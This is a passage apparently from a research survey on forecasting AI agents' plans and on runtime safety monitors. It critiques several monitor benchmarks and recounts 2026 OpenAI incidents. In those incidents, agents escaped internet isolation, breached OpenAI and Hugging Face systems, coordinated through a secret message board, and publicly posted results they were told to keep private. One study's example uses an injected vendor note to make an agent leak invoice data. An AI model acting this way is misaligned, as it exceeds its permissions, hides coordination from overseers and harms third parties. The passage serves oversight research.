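| SWE-bench Verified | 23.5 | 47.9 | 22.3 | 13.6 | 5.9 | 3.6 |
| WebArena | 42.2 | 65.9 | 59.1 | 39.7 | 18.4 | 5.4 |

On Mind2Web, the largest of the four sets, the share falls from 62% for the shortest plans to 4% for those with more than ten steps. A simple calculation shows that this is close to what compounding errors would produce. Suppose that the agent keeps each step with the same probability $q$, independently of the others, so that it keeps a plan of $n$ steps with probability $q^n$. Taking the midpoint of each range as the plan length gives

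$$0.315^{1/4.5} = 0.77, \qquad 0.179^{1/6.5} = 0.77, \qquad 0.086^{1/9} = 0.76.$$

The longest group has no midpoint, but an average length of twelve steps would again give 0.77. For plans of four or more steps, the results fit a probability of about 0.77 per step, which implies that a ten-step plan would survive about 7% of the time. Errors therefore compound in subgoal forecasts based on declared plans, as they can in action forecasts.

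A constant rate does not fit every case. The same calculation for Qwen on ALFWorld gives 0.80 for plans of four or five steps but only 0.61 for plans of eight to ten. On WebArena, the rate is higher but also declines, from 0.89 to 0.83. With another model, Gemma-4-26B, the share of plans kept on Mind2Web falls only slightly beyond six steps, from 13.4% to 11.3%.

Part of the decline with length may have other causes. Agents could take at most 24 actions, so those with long plans may have run out of actions. Longer plans also tended to be of a different type. On Mind2Web, Qwen kept 51.0% of its sequential plans, which averaged 3.6 steps, but only 17.3% of its hierarchical plans, which divide the task into subgoals with steps beneath them and averaged 6.6 steps. It kept only 25.8% of its predefined plans, even though these averaged 4.1 steps, so type seems to matter as well as length. Agents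 may also write longer plans for harder tasks.

The matching was uncertain. Two people independently judged 100 of the ALFWorld runs and agreed on 71% of them. Corrected for chance, their agreement was only 0.35, on a scale where 1 is full agreement. The program's agreement with each person was about the same, at 0.31 and 0.34. It may often be unclear whether an agent has kept to its plan, especially if it skips a step that turned out to be unnecessary.

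Many of the declared steps were also very small. In one ALFWorld run, the plan was to go to the countertop, take a mug, go to the sink, clean the mug, go to the coffee machine and put the mug in it. The agent took seven actions to complete these six steps, adding only a visit to a second countertop, so the plan barely grouped actions together. The decline shows that long lists of small declared steps are unreliable, but broader subgoals such as "clean the mug" might stay reliable for longer.

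Agents seem to act against what they state less often over very short horizons. Bouzenia and Pradel compared each thought that the coding agents wrote with the action immediately after it, and describe mismatches as rare but strongly associated with failure. Each thought covers only one action, and the agent writes it after seeing the latest result, whereas an agent that plans at the start has to anticipate all the results in between.

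Oota and colleagues also tested programs that make declared plans more reliable by passing the agent one part at a time, so that it has to take up the parts in order. This fixes the order but does not ensure that the agent will finish. On SWE-bench Verified, agents based on DeepSeek-V4-Flash wrote hierarchical plans with 13.7 parts on average and completed only 2.0 of them within the limit. An observer could confidently predict which part such an agent would take up next but would know little about how far it would get.

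### Why the figures differ

Differences in scoring partly explain how tool similarity can be 0.87 when agents abandon most of their longer plans. Yagubyan gives partial credit, so one different call in a long run barely lowers the score, while Oota and colleagues count a plan as broken if a single step is missing. If an agent kept each step of a ten-step plan independently with probability 0.87, it would keep 8.7 steps on average but the whole plan only 25% of the time.

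Yagubyan also makes a different comparison, between runs by the same agent. Two runs can be identical even if both depart from the plan, so an agent can be highly consistent and still be bad at describing what it will do. In that case, a forecaster should learn from past runs and give the agent's statements less weight. A forecaster trained on runs paired with declared plans could use both sources by learning which steps the agent tends to skip.

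Unlike the other two sets of results, the plan-compliance scores from Liu, Dehghan and colleagues compare each run with a plan that the developer wrote. A run can score high even when it is hard to predict as a whole, because there are only four phases, repeating a phase doesn't affect the score, and the labels fix part of the order. Only these results involve substantial merging of steps, but they don't include how often an agent repeats the same phase sequence on the same task. That figure is needed to tell whether merging steps makes runs more regular than dropping arguments does.

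For an observer who has only the agent's declared plan, the length of the forecast matters most. At 0.77 per step, the next two steps would both hold 59% of the time, but all of the next ten would hold only 7% of the time. The observer could ask for a new plan every few steps and rely only on its first steps. Asking might change the agent's behaviour, however, as it did for DeepSeek-V3, whose compliance improved when the standard plan was repeated. Short forecasts would also be little help to an observer who needs to know at the start of a run what the agent will be doing near the end.

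## Safety tests and incidents

A forecast only a few steps ahead can still prevent harm if it comes before the harmful action. Several studies from 2026 tested this with monitors, programs that watch an agent's run and can stop it. The researchers marked where each run became harmful and checked whether the monitor had raised an alarm by then. Some monitors use a very coarse description of the run and others read every action in full, so the results suggest what each kind of description misses.

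### Forecasting violations from five risk levels

*SAFETYDRIFT* (Dhodapkar and Pishori, 2026) presents a monitor that reduces everything an agent has done so far to one of five risk levels: safe, mild, elevated, critical or violated. Dhodapkar and Pishori wrote 40 tasks, ten in each of four categories, and ran an agent based on Claude Sonnet on each task five to ten times in a simulated environment. The 357 runs averaged 8.3 steps. The only other model they tried was Claude Haiku, from the same family, in 19 more runs.

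After each step, the monitor records the most sensitive data the agent has accessed so far, the most powerful type of tool it has used, and whether its latest action can be undone. Twelve rules turn these three facts into a risk level. For example, an agent that has read sensitive data and saved it to a file is usually at the mild level. If it has also used the network, it is at the critical level. If its latest action, such as sending an email, also can't be undone, it is at the violated level and stays there.

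This description drops most of the detail of each action but does not merge steps, because every step gets its own risk level. The risk levels are not subgoals, but the method resembles the repair discussed earlier, except that each risk level, rather than each subgoal, has a probability of harm.

Dhodapkar and Pishori modelled the sequence of levels as a Markov chain. They estimated the probability of each move from 285 training runs:

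| Current level | Next: safe | Mild | Elevated | Critical | Violated |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safe | 0.54 | 0.32 | 0.14 | – | – |
| Mild | – | 0.74 | 0.13 | 0.00 | 0.13 |
| Elevated | – | – | 0.81 | 0.12 | 0.07 |
| Critical | – | – | – | 0.93 | 0.07 |
| Violated | – | – | – | – | 1.00 |

If $P$ is this table written as a matrix, the probability of a violation within $h$ steps is the entry of $P^h$ in the row for the current level and the column for "violated". From the mild level, the probability is 0.13 + 0.74 × 0.13 + 0.13 × 0.07 ≈ 0.24 within two steps and 0.463 within five.

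Dhodapkar and Pishori conclude from their model, rather than from observation, that every agent would eventually commit a violation if it ran indefinitely without supervision. In the model, every level has some chance of leading to a violation and an agent cannot return from one, so the probability of a violation approaches 1 as the number of steps grows. The actual runs were finite, and 171 of the 357 ended without a violation.

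The monitor uses a separate matrix for each category of task and raises an alarm when the probability of a violation within the next few steps passes a threshold. On 72 test runs, it caught 94.7% of the runs with a violation, on average 3.7 steps in advance, and falsely flagged 11.8% of the safe runs. A language model that evaluated each action in isolation caught 52.6% and falsely flagged 38.2%. Giving the model the three most recent actions raised these figures to 57.9% and 47.1%.

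### How much the current level predicts

Dhodapkar and Pishori also tested whether the current level is enough to predict the next one. Predictions from the current level alone were right 75.3% of the time, compared with 81.6% from the last two levels and 83.6% from the last three. A statistical test rejected the assumption that only the current level matters, so the five levels are not a lumpable grouping of the agent's states.

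In every row of the table, the most probable next level is the current one, so a forecaster that names the most probable level always predicts no change. If the accuracy test used these pooled probabilities, the 75.3% accuracy is the share of cases in which the level stayed the same. With that as the baseline, the skill score defined earlier is 0 for one level, 0.26 for two and 0.34 for three.

Earlier levels probably help in part because they indicate the kind of task. In the pooled data, a run at the mild level is more likely to reach a violation within five steps than a run at the critical level (46.3% against 29.5%). Dhodapkar and Pishori explain that mild levels are especially common in communication tasks, all of which ended in violations. Within each task category, risk does rise with the level.

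### Task type as a rival explanation

The categories differ so much that an observer could do well by looking only at the task.

| Category | Runs | Runs with a violation | Runs without |
|---|---|---|---|
| Research and communication | 100 | 100 | 0 |
| Data handling | 100 | 80 | 20 |
| System administration | 90 | 4 | 86 |
| Code debugging | 67 | 2 | 65 |

A monitor that ignored the agent's behaviour and flagged every run in the first two categories would catch 180 of the 186 violations (96.8%) and falsely flag 20 of the 171 safe runs (11.7%). Dhodapkar and Pishori do not report these rates, which are calculated from the totals.

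The match is even closer for the test runs. Dhodapkar and Pishori set aside about a fifth of the runs for testing and kept the mix of categories and violations the same. A proportional split would put 20 communication runs in the test set, all with violations, and 20 data-handling runs, 16 of them with violations. Flagging all 40 would catch 36 of the 38 violations (94.7%) and falsely flag four of the 34 safe runs (11.8%), which exactly matches the monitor's scores.

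The model's own probabilities may explain this. The probability of a violation within five steps was 56% to 67% from every level in data-handling tasks, but below 5% from every level in the two technical categories. A single threshold anywhere between these ranges would flag every data-handling run and no technical run. Dhodapkar and Pishori say the monitor typically raises its alarm at the mild level, so the agent's behaviour may have affected when the alarm came. But there is no sign in the overall scores that behaviour helped determine which runs the monitor flagged.

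An observer who knows which tasks are risky can decide where to focus checks, but can't predict from that alone which run of a risky task will go wrong. A better test of the monitor would be its accuracy on data-handling tasks alone, where one run in five was safe.

### Labels that ignore the content of actions

The definition of a violation is also a problem. Only two of the twelve rules assign the violated level, and both require the agent to have accessed sensitive data or credentials, used a network tool, and just done something that can't be undone. Both apply regardless of what the agent sent.

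An agent whose task is to read client records and email a summary can reach the violated level by doing its job properly. Dhodapkar and Pishori acknowledge that in some of their "violations" the agent may have removed the sensitive content before sending the email, which would inflate the violation rate for communication tasks. Whether these runs caused any harm depends on the text of the email. That text is an argument, the part of an action that varied most between Yagubyan's repeated runs.

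This also affects the comparison with the language-model judge. The scoring could count a harmless email that the judge correctly allowed as a missed violation, so some of the gap between 52.6% and 94.7% may come from the labels rather than the judge's ability.

The rules can also miss real harm. An agent that read only internal files and then deleted backups to free disk space would stay at the mild level, however important the backups were. The low violation rates for system administration and debugging are therefore weak evidence of how often agents destroyed data in those tasks.

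### Violations that no single action shows

Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues (2026), in *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow*, studied violations that depend on the content an agent sends. They distinguished local violations, which an observer can recognise from one action and its arguments, from cumulative ones, which are recognisable only by relating an action to earlier steps.

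In their main example, a user asks an agent to reconcile supplier invoices and send an external auditor only the summary totals. Instructions hidden in a vendor's note lead the agent to copy raw invoice rows into a file called report.csv. The agent then asks for permission to send that file to the auditor. The tool, the recipient and the file name are all acceptable, and only the origin of the file's contents reveals the problem. An observer who correctly forecast "prepare the report, then send it" would have had no warning of the violation, and neither would one who correctly forecast the exact command that sends the file.

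Their monitor therefore records which files the agent made from which data and compares each proposed action with the user's original restriction. In a test on 120 violating and 120 harmless actions, it caught 38 of 40 local violations (95.0%) and 69 of 80 cumulative ones (86.2%), with five false alarms. The difference between the two detection rates could be due to chance, especially since the 240 cases were scripted variants of only 24 pairs of scenarios.

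Stronger evidence comes from tests in which Hossain and colleagues removed parts of the monitor. It caught 48 of the 80 cumulative violations without the links between files and their sources, 30 without comparing actions with the user's restriction, and 16 without any memory of earlier steps. A forecaster of cumulative harm would presumably need the same information about data and permissions, whether it predicted subgoals or commands.

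The researchers also tested 80 volunteers, divided among four interfaces, by asking each to approve or deny 12 requests from an agent, half of which were violations. Volunteers who saw only a short description of the action approved 55.0% of the violating requests. Those who also saw the exact arguments approved 43.3%. Adding the user's restriction and a log of all earlier steps reduced this to 32.5%. The fourth interface contained the same facts as the log but also stated the combined effect of the action and the relevant earlier steps, such as "The attachment was built from raw invoice rows." Volunteers who used it approved 24.2% of the violating requests.

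More detail and more history therefore both seem to have helped, although the log was introduced together with the user's restriction, so its separate effect is unknown. The benefit of the fourth interface over the log is also uncertain, since the estimated reduction after adjustment was 7.9 percentage points, with a 95% interval from a reduction of 19.7 points to an increase of 3.8. Greater caution also reduced approval of legitimate requests, from 91.7% with the short description to 85.8% with the fourth interface.

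The next table shows how many violating requests people approved with the two most informative interfaces. The groups overlap.

| Type of violation | Log of earlier steps | Statement of combined effect |
|---|---|---|
| Local | 10 of 40 | 7 of 40 |
| Cumulative | 29 of 80 | 22 of 80 |
| In a 12-step workflow | 20 of 60 | 13 of 60 |
| Dependent on several linked steps | 7 of 30 | 7 of 30 |

With the log, people approved 25% of local violations and 36% of cumulative ones, so having the full record did not ensure that they connected the steps. Hossain and colleagues point out that the statement of combined effect did not help with violations that depended on several linked steps. People approved 23% of these with either interface, which is below the overall rate for cumulative violations, but 30 decisions per interface are too few for a firm conclusion.

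The volunteers knew only what the interface showed them about the agent, and half of the requests they reviewed were violations. Someone who approves hundreds of harmless requests between violations may pay less attention than the volunteers did.

### How early a warning can come

The volunteers made their decisions just before the violating action. An earlier warning would leave more time to respond, but an observer can give one only if the run already looks different from a harmless run.

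A violation may not be predictable from the steps before it. *STEPSAFE* (Gu, Gao and colleagues, 2026) trained a monitor partly on 512 pairs of runs written by a language model. Each pair contains an unsafe run and a harmless run with the same goal. The two are identical until the action that breaks the rule, where one element differs, such as a permission or a recipient. An alarm at any earlier step would stop both runs. If the two runs are equally common, an observer who has seen only the shared steps can do no better than forecast a 50% chance of a violation, however detailed the description of those steps.

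These pairs show that early warning can be impossible, but they don't show how often, and real runs may diverge sooner. Gu and colleagues took 1,260 unsafe runs from existing benchmarks and marked the last step at which stopping the agent would still prevent the harm. The larger of their two monitors first intervened at exactly that step in 29.3% of runs, earlier in about 60%, and too late or never in 10.9%.

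For the smaller monitor they give a fuller breakdown:

| First intervention | Share of unsafe runs |
|---|---|
| Two or more actions before the last preventable step | 19.5% |
| One action before | 29.4% |
| At the last preventable step | 29.7% |
| Too late or never | 21.3% |

Gu and colleagues count the middle two rows as timely and interventions two or more actions in advance as premature, because these may stop harmless work or be false alarms that happened to occur in an unsafe run. The monitor's training penalised alarms before the first visible sign of risk, and the benchmark runs were short. The table therefore shows how early this monitor learned to intervene, but doesn't establish the longest warning possible.

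A monitor can easily warn early if it flags almost every run. ShieldAgent, another monitor in the same comparison, failed to stop 4.7% of unsafe runs in time, but it flagged 65.3% of safe ones. The larger StepSafe monitor failed to stop 21.7% of unsafe runs in time and flagged 25.2% of safe ones. The five-level monitor's 3.7 steps of warning need the same scrutiny, since an alarm based on the type of task could come before the agent had done anything.

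Sun, Zhou and colleagues (2026) tested 16 language models as monitors in *PASTABench* and found that premature alarms were common. They had DeepSeek-R1 write 1,139 runs in which a hazard gradually develops, and marked a window in each from the first sign of risk to just before irreversible harm. A monitor succeeded if it stopped the run within the window and correctly identified which of 13 types of risk was involved. The best model, GPT-4o, succeeded in 40.74% of runs. It intervened too early in 31.1% and too late in 0.7%.

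The remaining 27.5% fell into neither group but still failed, so GPT-4o had problems with diagnosis as well as timing. Sun and colleagues do not make clear whether runs that a monitor never stopped count as late. Averaged over the 16 models, 46.6% of interventions were too early. Newer models may do better. The benchmark can't measure false alarms on harmless runs because every run contains a hazard.

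One run shows how a coarse description can cause a premature alarm. An agent booking a flight reached the payment stage in the second round, and Llama-3.1-8B stopped it there, apparently because payments can be risky. GPT-4o did not stop the agent until the sixth round, when a mismatch in the passenger's name gave the first sign of a real problem. A harmless booking would also include the subgoal "pay for the flight", so telling the two apart requires a detail of the booking, in this case the passenger's name.

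Sun and colleagues tested how much models relied on alarming words by replacing them throughout the benchmark with neutral ones, such as "culinary implement" for "knife". Before the change, Gemini 2.5 Pro and QwQ-32B each raised the alarm prematurely in more than 60% of runs. After it, Gemini 2.5 Pro's alarm moved from premature to inside the window in 115 runs, compared with 27 for QwQ-32B. Sun and colleagues conclude that the closed models they tested were better at following how a risk develops, while the open ones depended more on vocabulary.

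The monitors did worst when the danger was a missing step, such as a skipped safety check. They identified this risk in time in 0% to 32.6% of runs, depending on the model. A subgoal forecast might be more useful here, because a predicted sequence that goes straight from "enter card details" to "link card" would show that the agent was about to skip verification. This is untested, and it would work only if the subgoal vocabulary included verification as a separate step.

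### Two incidents at OpenAI

Tests cover only the kinds of failure their designers thought to include. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes failures that the company's existing tests had missed. They came to light in or shortly before July 2026, during limited internal use of a model trained for long-running tasks. OpenAI paused access to the model, built new tests from the failures, added monitoring of whole runs, and then restored limited access.

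OpenAI notes that a persistent model has more opportunities to take unwanted actions. A small risk for each subgoal adds up over a long run, as in the earlier calculation.

Whether an observer could have recognised the harm from a subgoal forecast in such a case is a matter of judgement and depends on how the subgoals are worded. For example, a developer might tell a long-running agent to keep its results private, and the agent might then post them in a public code repository. An observer would probably not have recognised the harm from the forecast "share the results", because sharing results with colleagues may be part of the task, but would have recognised it from "publish the results" if they also knew about the instruction. The two forecasts differ in the audience, which a short list of subgoals could easily leave out.

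The second incident was more serious. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) reports that, during internal cybersecurity tests in July, OpenAI's models got around controls meant to isolate them from the internet. They then compromised parts of OpenAI's own research infrastructure and the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data sets. The models were running with reduced safeguards and communicated with one another through unauthorised channels.

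A forecast of the agents' overall goal would very probably have given no warning. Fortune (2026) quotes OpenAI's description of the models as acting "in pursuit of solving the evaluation problem", and a well-behaved agent would have had the same goal. At least at that level of description, the harm came from how the agents pursued it.

Predicting smaller subgoals might have revealed the problem. "Gain access to the internet" would have been an obvious warning in a test designed to keep agents offline. "Exploit a vulnerability" would not, because a cybersecurity test can assign that work, and whether the agent is allowed to do it depends on the target. A useful subgoal forecast would therefore have needed to include the target, which broad labels omit.

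Even afterwards, accounts of the agents' purpose differed. Fortune reported in July that the agents were looking for answers to the test in Hugging Face's data. In August, METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI agents, judged that they seemed to be trying mainly to understand how the test's scoring program worked. Predicting the subgoal in advance would have been even harder, but stopping the agents from accessing outside systems would not have required knowing why they were trying to.

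According to CyberScoop (2026), OpenAI found that the behaviour had emerged in its research environment more than two months before the July break-in. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that the company missed or failed to act on several signs that its models were exploiting security flaws and breaking out of their test environments. If observers had reviewed those earlier runs, they could have added "leave the test environment" to a subgoal vocabulary before July, and a forecaster trained on them might then have given that subgoal a noticeable probability.

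OpenAI also claims in its *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (2026) that the safeguards in its public products would have recognised the incident as unsafe. This is the company's own assessment after the event, and it concerns detecting unsafe behaviour rather than forecasting it.

Forecasts for individual agents might have missed the coordination between them. At OpenAI's request, the research organisations METR and Redwood Research examined the events of 7 to 13 July. Their analysis focuses on how the agents used a secret message board to carry out the attack together, according to Fortune (2026). An observer who followed one agent at a time might have correctly predicted "read the messages" and "reply" without learning what the group was about to do. To forecast the attack, the observer would have had to combine the agents' records and predict a subgoal for the whole group.
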